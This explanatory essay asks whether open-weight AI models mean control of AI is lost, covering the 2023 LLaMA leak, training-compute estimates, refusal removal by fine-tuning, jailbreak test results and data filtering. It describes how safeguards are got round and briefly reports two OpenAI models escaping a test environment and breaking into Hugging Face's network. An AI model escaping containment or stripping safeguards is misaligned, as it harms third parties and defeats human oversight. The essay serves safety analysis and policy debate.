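# Does the spread of open-weight AI models mean that control of AI is already lost?

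## Open weights and the argument that control is already lost

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on suitable hardware and alter it. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's computers, and outsiders use the model through a website or a programming interface, as with ChatGPT or Claude. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among today's capable open-weight models. All four are Chinese, and they generally trail the best American closed models.

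Since March 2023, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA language model leaked, engineers, academics and commentators have argued that the spread of downloadable models makes it futile to restrict AI. They have used this control-is-lost argument against licences for AI developers, export controls on chips, proposals to pause research, and the safeguards (trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans) that companies use to try to stop harmful use. These targets are very different, and knowing how people build and run a model helps explain why the difference matters.

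### Weights, training and compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, converts them into numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition to predict the next token. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the software multiplies by, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values. The training software gives the model a passage, measures how wrong its predictions were, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that changes how an existing model behaves. Inference is running a finished model to get outputs.

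All of this takes compute, meaning both the arithmetic and the chips that do it. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a simple rule gives the total for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward from the error takes about four, because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on both the weights and the intermediate values that pass between layers. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train the model.

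The rule is an approximation that leaves out some of the computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the calculation should count only the active parameters. The rule also covers only the main training run, not failed experiments or reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces large amounts of text and the training software rewards the better attempts.

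Inference skips the backward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, a thousand-token answer takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the training run used as much compute as some 47 billion such answers. Running the model still takes serious equipment, because at two bytes per parameter the weights fill 810 gigabytes, more than ten H100s can hold in memory. Much smaller models exist, and Hedlin notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device.

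"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, point out that many developers publish the weights but keep back the training data and the full code. Someone who downloads such a model can run, study and fine-tune it, but the weights alone are not enough to rebuild it from scratch, let alone build its successor.

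### What "control" can mean

A developer can recall a closed model after release by switching off access to it, but it cannot recall open weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

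Control over use is the power to govern what people do with a model they can run. The developer of a closed model can log requests, refuse them, ban users and fix faults once they are found. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave an example in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024). When people used a closed Microsoft image generator to make nude pictures of Taylor Swift, Microsoft quickly fixed the generator. Offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, had also become a common tool for making intimate images of real people without their consent, but no fix was possible because users who have the model can remove its guardrails. The law can still punish people who make or distribute such images, so some control over use remains.

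Control over the frontier, the most capable models at a given date, is the power to govern who trains stronger models in the future, and when. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that holders of an open model "can use it but not improve upon it". If he is right, publishing one model does not make its users rivals of the leading laboratories.

The last kind of control is over scale, meaning the power to govern who can run very many copies of a capable model. Running a million AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H100 that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can run about ten such agents, so a million would need around 100,000 chips. In practice they would need more, because chips work less efficiently when generating text than when training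 models. Although the weights are free to download, anyone operating at this scale would have to pay for the chips, and a building full of them is hard to hide.

### The argument, step by step

Different writers stress different parts of the control-is-lost argument, but a full version runs like this:

1. Nobody can recall weights after their release.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards.
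3. Open-weight models follow the frontier closely, and at low cost.
4. Some supplier will always release the next one.
5. Therefore restricting AI is futile.

The first two premises are about models already published. If they are true, nobody can recall those models or rely on their refusals to control how people use them. But the conclusion is about AI in general, including models not yet trained and the number of copies anyone can run. Few countries can build a good jet engine, even though nobody can recall the published textbooks on the subject. Similarly, one can accept both premises and still think that governments could decide who trains the next, stronger model.

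Premises three and four extend the argument to future models and, together with the first, make it much stronger. A capability stays out of circulation only while every developer able to supply it holds back, so a single release is enough to end the restraint. If open models arrive six months behind closed ones, any rule that confines a dangerous capability to closed services will hold for about six months. This is a serious problem for control over use.

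The argument still does not establish that control of the frontier is lost. A developer that stays six months behind is not setting the pace. If the leaders slowed down, a developer that relies on its own chips and research would catch up and pass them, while one that mostly copies their methods and outputs would slow down too. The conclusion about the frontier requires the premise that developers can gather the compute for a leading model in ways that no government can detect or prevent. The conclusion about scale requires a similar premise about the chips for inference.

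Whether a restriction is futile also depends on how long it needs to work. Delaying the spread of a capability by a few months may be enough if the aim is to let software companies repair their products first, but not if the aim is to keep the capability from criminals for good. Hedlin cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that in July 2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Whether that is long enough depends on what defenders can get done in that time.

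Premise four is a forecast about what particular companies will do. Only organisations that can train a model near the frontier can publish one. Those organisations can be located, and they answer to governments and investors. They may well go on publishing, but "always" is a strong claim, because a change of business plan or of law could end the practice.

### Who has argued it, and how much they claim is lost

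The best-known early statement of this argument is an internal Google document from April 2023. In it, an engineer whom Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over the public community tinkering with LLaMA. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in their chip-industry newsletter, SemiAnalysis, as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note that they disagreed with it. Sernau wrote that companies are deceiving themselves when they try to keep tight control over how people use their models. He said "this control is a fiction" because anyone with an unapproved purpose can pick a freely available model instead.

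Sernau's evidence was the low cost of adapting a model. Within weeks of the leak, university groups had turned LLaMA into conversational models such as Vicuna, for $300, and Koala, for $100. When users compared Koala with ChatGPT, more than half of their judgements either favoured Koala or showed no preference. Sernau singled out a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a model's weight matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model runs on *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536, or 256 times fewer. A person with one good graphics card can train that many in an evening.

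This is good evidence that control over use was weakening. It is much weaker evidence about the frontier, because every one of those cheap projects began with weights that Meta had paid to train. Sernau did predict that open-source alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's models unless the company changed its stance. Three and a half years later, they are close behind but have not eclipsed them. The memo was also business advice. Sernau recommended that Google publish some small models of its own and take the lead in the open community, and did not discuss what governments should do.

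Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote the statement that people most often recall from the DeepSeek episode. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. In the headline of *Import AI 397*, the 27 January issue of his newsletter, Clark wrote that "AI proliferation is guaranteed" (Clark, 2025). DeepSeek had used R1 to produce 800,000 worked samples and fine-tuned other companies' ordinary open models on them, which turned those models into reasoning models. Clark argued that anyone who wanted to control AI would therefore have to control the services that might leak such samples, as well as basic resources such as compute and electricity. OpenAI had been hiding its models' chains of thought, which made them harder to collect, but Clark wrote that with R1 public,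 "all these forms of control have become moot".

The phrase could include the control of compute, mentioned two paragraphs earlier, or only the guarding of reasoning samples. The narrower reading fits the rest of the passage better, since Clark goes on to say that R1 can turn any other "sufficiently powerful base model" into a reasoner, and somebody has to train that base model first. Clark's later conduct also suggests that Clark does not now hold the broader view. In July 2026 Clark signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, described in Simon Willison's Weblog's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signers asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. A person who thought control over the frontier was already moot would have little reason to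 sign. Clark may have held the broader view in early 2025 and later dropped it.

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, supplies the missing premise about compute in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published on 10 July 2023. The essay responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard (2023) called attempts to control the use of AI "pointless and ineffective". He argued that models are just numbers, easy to steal and copy, and that any large company or government could find the $100 million or so that a model like GPT-4 then cost. He also called limits on training compute "impossible to enforce", because people all over the world can link their machines over the internet and train a model together. Gamers own the same kind of chip that AI developers use, and in 2023 they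 had more computing capacity than the AI industry. Projects such as Folding@home had already persuaded volunteers to lend their computers to science. On this view, the white paper's rules could be enforced only by surveilling every computer and bombing data centres.

If pooled home computers could train frontier models, no government could control the frontier. But Howard conceded that such a campaign would be difficult to organise, and developments since then have not supported the prediction. The leading open-weight models of 2026 come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, not from volunteers pooling home computers.

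Howard's two main complaints, that strict rules would fail and that they would give a few companies a terrible concentration of power, are also in tension, because rules that failed completely would not concentrate power. Howard seems to mean a partial failure, in which thieves, rich firms and states get the full models while the law-abiding public gets only a restricted service. That worry is coherent, and it is compatible with the rules having a large effect. Howard proposed regulating risky applications and requiring disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, while leaving development unregulated.

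Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They define nonproliferation as any policy that seeks to limit the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls on hardware, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open weights, and they call it "infeasible to enforce". They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that the cost of a state-of-the-art model is insignificant for states and rich organisations, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else. Malicious actors can ignore licensing rules, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training runs need less hardware.

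"Infeasible" here means very hard politically and practically, but possible in principle. They write that success would take "unprecedented levels of international coordination". Half of their objection concerns what would happen if the policy worked for a while. A world that relies on a few guarded models has single points of failure, and it will have built no other defences when that protection fails. They prefer resilience, which means spending on defences where an attack would land, such as email filters, software patches and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that open releases, which promote resilience if AI remains an ordinary technology, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

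Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, and they say AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They argue that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months, so restriction delays them by "at most a few months, not years". They still see a use for those months, because good pre-release testing could give defenders time to prepare.

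The claim about bottlenecks matters a great deal because advanced chips are the obvious candidate for the role in AI that uranium plays in nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor treat US chip controls as a modest measure that does little to stop dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible, since open weights and public services spread them anyway. That argument concerns the use of AI, but their own 2024 essay in Princeton Engineering suggests that resources do limit who can build frontier models. They wrote that open models were then a step below the leading closed ones "because of a disparity in resources used to train them". GPT-4 had reportedly cost over $100 million and Llama 2 under $5 million.

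The most sweeping recent claim comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier, whose Foreign Policy article *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) concludes that "all attempts at control" are futile, including limited release, export controls on models and chips, blocked queries, kill switches and a pause in research. In July, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Schneier's conclusion rests on the argument that nothing in the incident was special to OpenAI. A Czech company, Aisle, had reproduced the vulnerability-finding results of Anthropic's Mythos with a smaller model and a better harness, the software that directs a model's work. Moonshot had also just given away Kimi K3, which Schneier thought rivaled the American models in performance.

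The evidence about Aisle and Kimi K3 bears on only some items in that list. Blocking cyber queries in Claude does little against an attacker who can download Kimi K3, and it can hurt defenders. Hugging Face could not get OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to help analyse the attack, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. A pause in research or a limit on chip sales instead concerns whether anyone trains the successor to Kimi K3. Schneier dismisses those measures mainly because most rules apply in one country and agreement on global ones "feels like an impossible prospect". That may be right, but it is a judgement about diplomacy, and it would be about as strong if nobody had ever published a model's weights.

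### The same premises, the opposite conclusion

If nobody can recall a model or keep its safeguards in place after release, the decision about its risks has to come before release. Özcan and colleagues draw this conclusion, writing that open weights come with "no undo button" and that even well-meaning users can accidentally damage a model's safety training when they fine-tune it. They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated effectively, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

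In 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, for extra tests. It deliberately fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks because it assumed outsiders would do the same. It judged that the model did not pose substantially greater danger, and released it. Hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have since appeared, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, so the assumption was sound. However, OpenAI designed the test and judged the results itself, and no shared standard requires other developers to run one.

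Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar position in July 2026. He wrote that Anthropic does not advocate a ban on open-weight models as a category but wants safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It also wants measures to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments and to stop industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from weaker open competition. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) also argues that the frontier can still be controlled, though its writer works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has the opposite interest. The post calls for a halt to frontier development and says this does not require a ban on open weights, since smaller laboratories lack the enormous compute needed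 to turn today's open models into something much stronger.

Premise four is the main difficulty for anyone who wants control before release. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. A testing rule in Brussels or Washington does not bind a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou, and a single untested release is enough to make the capability widely available. Amodei's measures on chips and distillation in effect address this problem, because they would slow developers who never agreed to any test. How much they would slow them depends on how far those developers rely on imported chips and copying to stay close behind the frontier.

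## Why released weights cannot be recalled

### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published the code for running the model but meant the weights to go only to approved researchers. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta invited people in universities, government, civil society and industry to apply, and said it would grant access case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial use. Meta said it set these terms "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

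Successful applicants got a link and downloaded the weights to their own machines. From then on, the restriction depended on all of them keeping the files private. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent is a small file that lets people download a much larger one in pieces from one another, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down.

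A developer who goes by shawwn described what happened next in an interview on 6 March. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so shawwn looked through the files that had already arrived and found that the leaker had accidentally included the original download link. The link still worked, and it fetched the weights from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. shawwn told everyone about it, and Meta switched it off within two hours. Ninety minutes later, shawwn had put a complete copy on a Cloudflare storage service with free downloads, and assumed that thousands of people used it.

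Switching off the link was the closest Meta came to a recall. It worked perfectly on the one copy that Meta hosted.

In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak. It acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its way of sharing models with researchers, and Fortune (2023) reported that it would not end its open research practices. Meta also sent takedown requests. Hugging Face removed copies of the weights, and on 20 March Meta (2023) claimed copyright over LLaMA in a request to the code-sharing site GitHub to block access to shawwn's repository. GitHub removed the repository and every copy other users had made, 403 in all. But the repository held a script for downloading LLaMA, not the weights, and by then the torrent had been circulating for 17 days.

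Meanwhile, programmers had made the model much easier to run. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program meant to run LLaMA on a MacBook. It used quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. The smallest LLaMA, with 6.7 billion parameters, takes up about 13 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. At four bits, it takes up about 3.4 gigabytes, plus some extra for the numbers that scale the weights back to their proper range. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) ran this model and the 13-billion-parameter one on a laptop, and gave their quantized sizes as 4 gigabytes and just under 8. Meta's researchers had reported that the larger of the two beat GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, on most benchmarks. Running GPT-3 would usually have required several chips costing at least $8,000 each.

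Within two more days, other people had the smallest model running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and then on a Pixel 6 phone. The phone took 26 seconds per token, or about an hour for a hundred-word answer, which was too slow for practical use, but the laptop version was usable. Willison wrote that companies such as OpenAI had provided "a thin layer of defence" by controlling how people interacted with their models, and that now "even those controls are gone".

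Meta did keep some legal control. Companies still could not lawfully sell products built on LLaMA, so Willison expected the model to end up as a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed the licence. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, with public weights and terms that permitted many commercial uses.

U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee for privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak on 6 June 2023. They complained that LLaMA was now available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", and thought Meta should have foreseen this. They pointed out that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA would write it. They had little evidence of serious harm so far, and their examples of actual use were automated conversations on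 Tinder and Stanford's Alpaca, a chatbot built from LLaMA that its makers took offline after it gave false and troubling answers. They also granted that open models help outside researchers find and fix faults, and that closed ones could entrench a few large companies.

The senators asked what Meta had done since the leak to track LLaMA's distribution and limit the damage. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an online interface, or inside a restricted environment on Meta's computers. Either arrangement would have kept the weights in Meta's hands, but by June it was too late for either because the weights had already leaked.

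### What a recall would take

A set of weights is an ordinary data file. It does not need to contact its developer to work, so the developer has nothing to switch off. To withdraw a model, the developer would have to find everyone who has a copy and get them to delete it, including people who downloaded it anonymously or received it on a hard drive from a friend. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 concluded that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, says that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

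*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an essay on an AI safety forum, infers from past efforts to suppress illegal copies that a government would need extreme penalties and surveillance to eliminate nearly all copies of an open model, though it does not advocate them. Decades of copyright enforcement have not stopped people from pirating films and software. Even child sexual abuse material remains widely available, although many countries punish possession severely and put serious effort into enforcement.

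The comparison with piracy is a good one, though if anything it makes a recall look easier than it would be. Enforcement against piracy can succeed by making illegal copies rarer or more annoying to obtain than legal ones. A recall of a dangerous model has to reach the few people most determined to keep it, because one surviving copy is enough to start the spread again. A torrent works only while somebody is sharing the file, so an obscure model may eventually become hard to find, but a model's danger is unlikely to make people lose interest in it.

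Use of very large models is slightly easier to control because they are hard to run. Llama 3.1 405B fits on a cheap hard drive, but few people own the data-centre chips needed to run it at full precision. Many users therefore rely on a company that hosts the model, and governments can find such companies. That gives governments some power over use, but it does not let them recall copies people have already downloaded.

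### What Meta lost

The leak was permanent, but it did not give away the most capable AI of its day. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, reported that the largest model has 65.2 billion parameters and that they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives

6 × (6.52 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The hardware figures provide a check. The run used 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days, or 1,022,362 chip-hours. An A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision normally used for training, so the run could have used at most about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's chips would have run at a little under half their maximum speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. At the $2 an hour that shawwn quoted for an A100, the final run would have cost about $2 million, not counting earlier experiments.

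OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eleven days after the torrent appeared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 38 times as much as LLaMA. Epoch AI labels the estimate low-precision because OpenAI has not published the details. Even if the true figure were only a third of that, LLaMA's training compute would be less than a tenth of GPT-4's.

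LLaMA also trailed the frontier on test scores, though by less than the difference in compute might suggest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the largest LLaMA scored 63.4% and Google's PaLM scored 69.3%. Touvron and colleagues gave the state of the art as 77.4%, held by an OpenAI model that predated GPT-4. LLaMA matched or beat PaLM on several tests of common sense and reading. It was an excellent model for its size, and anyone with a good laptop could now run something comparable to the best model of 2020.

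### Safeguards that stay on the server

Most of the protections around a closed model are separate software on the company's servers, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them. These protections include request logs, user bans, and classifiers, which are smaller models that read each request or answer and block the dangerous ones.

AISI says that such measures require control over access and "cannot be universally applied" to a public model. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind GLM-5.2, can still filter requests and ban users on the version it hosts. But as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out, those protections disappear when someone runs the weights on their own hardware. Other companies can add filters too. The French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images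 against rules written in plain language. A hospital or school that runs an open model could find this very useful, but someone who wants harmful output will not use it.

Trained refusals are different because they are part of the weights. During safety training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, which changes the weights to make refusals more likely. The leaked LLaMA had no such training, so it would write the senators' fraudulent letter without any tampering. Most open models released today have had some safety training.

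Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge much more than it changes the knowledge itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden capability back. Anyone who has the weights can do that extra training. The cheap fine-tuning that impressed Luke Sernau at Google in 2023 can remove refusals as easily as it can teach a model to chat. Most users do not have to do it themselves, because Hugging Face hosts thousands of ready-made "uncensored" versions of advanced open models, according to Transformer.

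### What government testers found

Recent tests suggest that many users would not need an altered version. In 2026, AISI gave leading open models hacking tasks and found its work "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly when a task involved reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but it complied after AISI's testers tried again a few times.

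The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, got a more mixed result. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and usually did so even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

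The wording of the tasks probably explains this. A security engineer testing a company's defences does much the same work as a criminal hacker, and ExploitBench tasks don't mention a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2's safety training is real, but it mainly stops people who reveal their intent. The wording probably also explains why SaferAI, a nonprofit, judged the model more harshly. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. In CAISI's own biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

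CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using only prompts and did not test any version with its refusals removed, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Closed models can be jailbroken too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch those models for all their users at once.

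### Testing a model as an attacker would change it

If refusals can be removed this easily, testing a model as released is a poor measure of the harm it could do. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the standard model scored zero on a biology test that required long written answers, because it refused to respond. After OpenAI trained it further, it beat the baseline set by human experts.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve an existing model but could not build a similar one from scratch. They first made mild adjustments to the training that cut the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero,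 with no loss of general ability. They then used OpenAI's best methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this second step and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either biology or hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that o3, one of its closed models, fell below that threshold. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. It could not match human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that specific skill. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3. The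 hacking version also fell short of o3, which was itself well below "High" in that field.

OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model at biology, but usually by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues did not give DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 the same malicious training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become, and the true margin was probably smaller.

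This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it works badly as a rule for a long series of them. If each developer has to show only that its model is no more than slightly more dangerous than the last open one, the danger can keep growing without anyone breaking the rule. The Transformer article similarly complains that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against "a moving target". It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and published no comparable tests. A fixed threshold like "High" avoids the problem if the developer keeps to it even when competitors do not.

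Another weakness of testing before release is that attack methods improve. OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss using the methods of 2025, but the model will still be available when people have better ones. A company can retest a closed model each year and withdraw it if the results get worse.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive tampering. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous material scrambles its internal calculations, while its processing of ordinary material stays the same. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo this and similar methods with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (updates to the weights) or fewer. Some methods also damage the model. Earlier researchers found that one of them, TAR, made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, and still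 resisted fine-tuning poorly.

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at AISI and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, took the more basic approach of removing dangerous material from the training data, since a model cannot reveal what it never learned. Their filter searched each document for terms common in papers on hazardous biology. It kept documents with fewer than two such terms, which were more than 90% of the total, and flagged the rest. In one version, a small language model then read the flagged documents and kept the ones it judged harmless. The strictest version removed every flagged document. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

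They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They measured dangerous knowledge with a public four-choice test on subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. The questions are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for knowledge that a weapon-maker would want. Random guessing gives 25%, and the model trained on unfiltered data got about 50%. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on this test but just as well on general ones.

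The models also substantially resisted learning about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject, over as many as 10,000 steps. Their resistance was more than ten times what the older methods achieved. This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can be built into released weights and remain there.

The attack that the filtered model withstood used 300 million tokens of training text. By the usual rule, training a model of this size on that much text takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 chip could do in under nine hours at the speed assumed earlier for useful work. The attacker in OpenAI's tests could use hundreds of thousands of chip-hours. Filtering is therefore a real obstacle for a hobbyist, but nobody has shown that it would stop a well-funded laboratory. Such a laboratory would also need to collect a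 lot of specialised text, which may be harder than paying for the chips.

A simpler attack worked better, in which the researchers put the missing information into the prompt, as a web search would, and the filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking helped against this attack, so they combined it with filtering, but the combination failed against attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The weakness to supplied information matters more now than it would have in 2023, because people routinely connect models to search engines. But an attacker with a filtered model still has to find the right documents, and some of the most dangerous details may not be online.

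OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that partly filtering training data may achieve very little. The company removed hazardous material from the model's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well at biology. The two studies are compatible, since a model may still learn most of a subject from half the material. Wallace and colleagues also infer, more hopefully, that an attacker might not gain much by putting the missing biology data back.

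Filtering probably works better against some dangers than others. Much hazardous biology is specialised knowledge that a general assistant can do without, but hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and few people would want a model without them. A developer also has to choose to filter the data before training, so filtering cannot change models that people have already downloaded.

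### What a released copy cannot do

Released weights also do not change by themselves. A model does not learn from its conversations unless someone trains it on them, and a copy downloaded in March 2023 still contains the same numbers.

People can still get better at using a model after its weights are released. For several days after LLaMA leaked, the general opinion on Twitter was that it was terrible. shawwn found that Meta's sample code used poor settings for choosing each next word and let the model repeat itself endlessly. With different settings, the same weights produced fluent and detailed text. This is one more reason for developers to be cautious when they estimate what a model can do before releasing it. Better tools or more computing time per problem can also improve a model's results without changing its weights.

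Adding abilities to a model takes more training and therefore more compute, and a small amount of training brings only modest gains. When Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the largest LLaMA on instructions, its MMLU score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%, still well short of the record at the time, 77.4%. OpenAI's attempt to turn gpt-oss into a biology expert is stronger evidence, since it had a large budget and some of the best training methods available. The resulting model was still no better overall than a closed model OpenAI had released four months earlier.

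*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* warns that people outside the big laboratories will use open models to develop powerful systems. The paper is right that they would start with a valuable asset that nobody could take away. But they would have to pay for the remaining development, and the leading laboratories keep advancing. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. At that rate, it could perform all the computation used to train the largest LLaMA in about an hour.

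Open models are far better now than in 2023 because companies with large computing clusters trained new ones and released the weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published 16 months after the leak, took about 70 times as much compute to train as the leaked model.

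## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The gap between open and closed models changes with every release. Researchers usually express it as a lag. They take an open model's score on a test, find the first day on which a closed model scored at least as high, and count the time between the two results.

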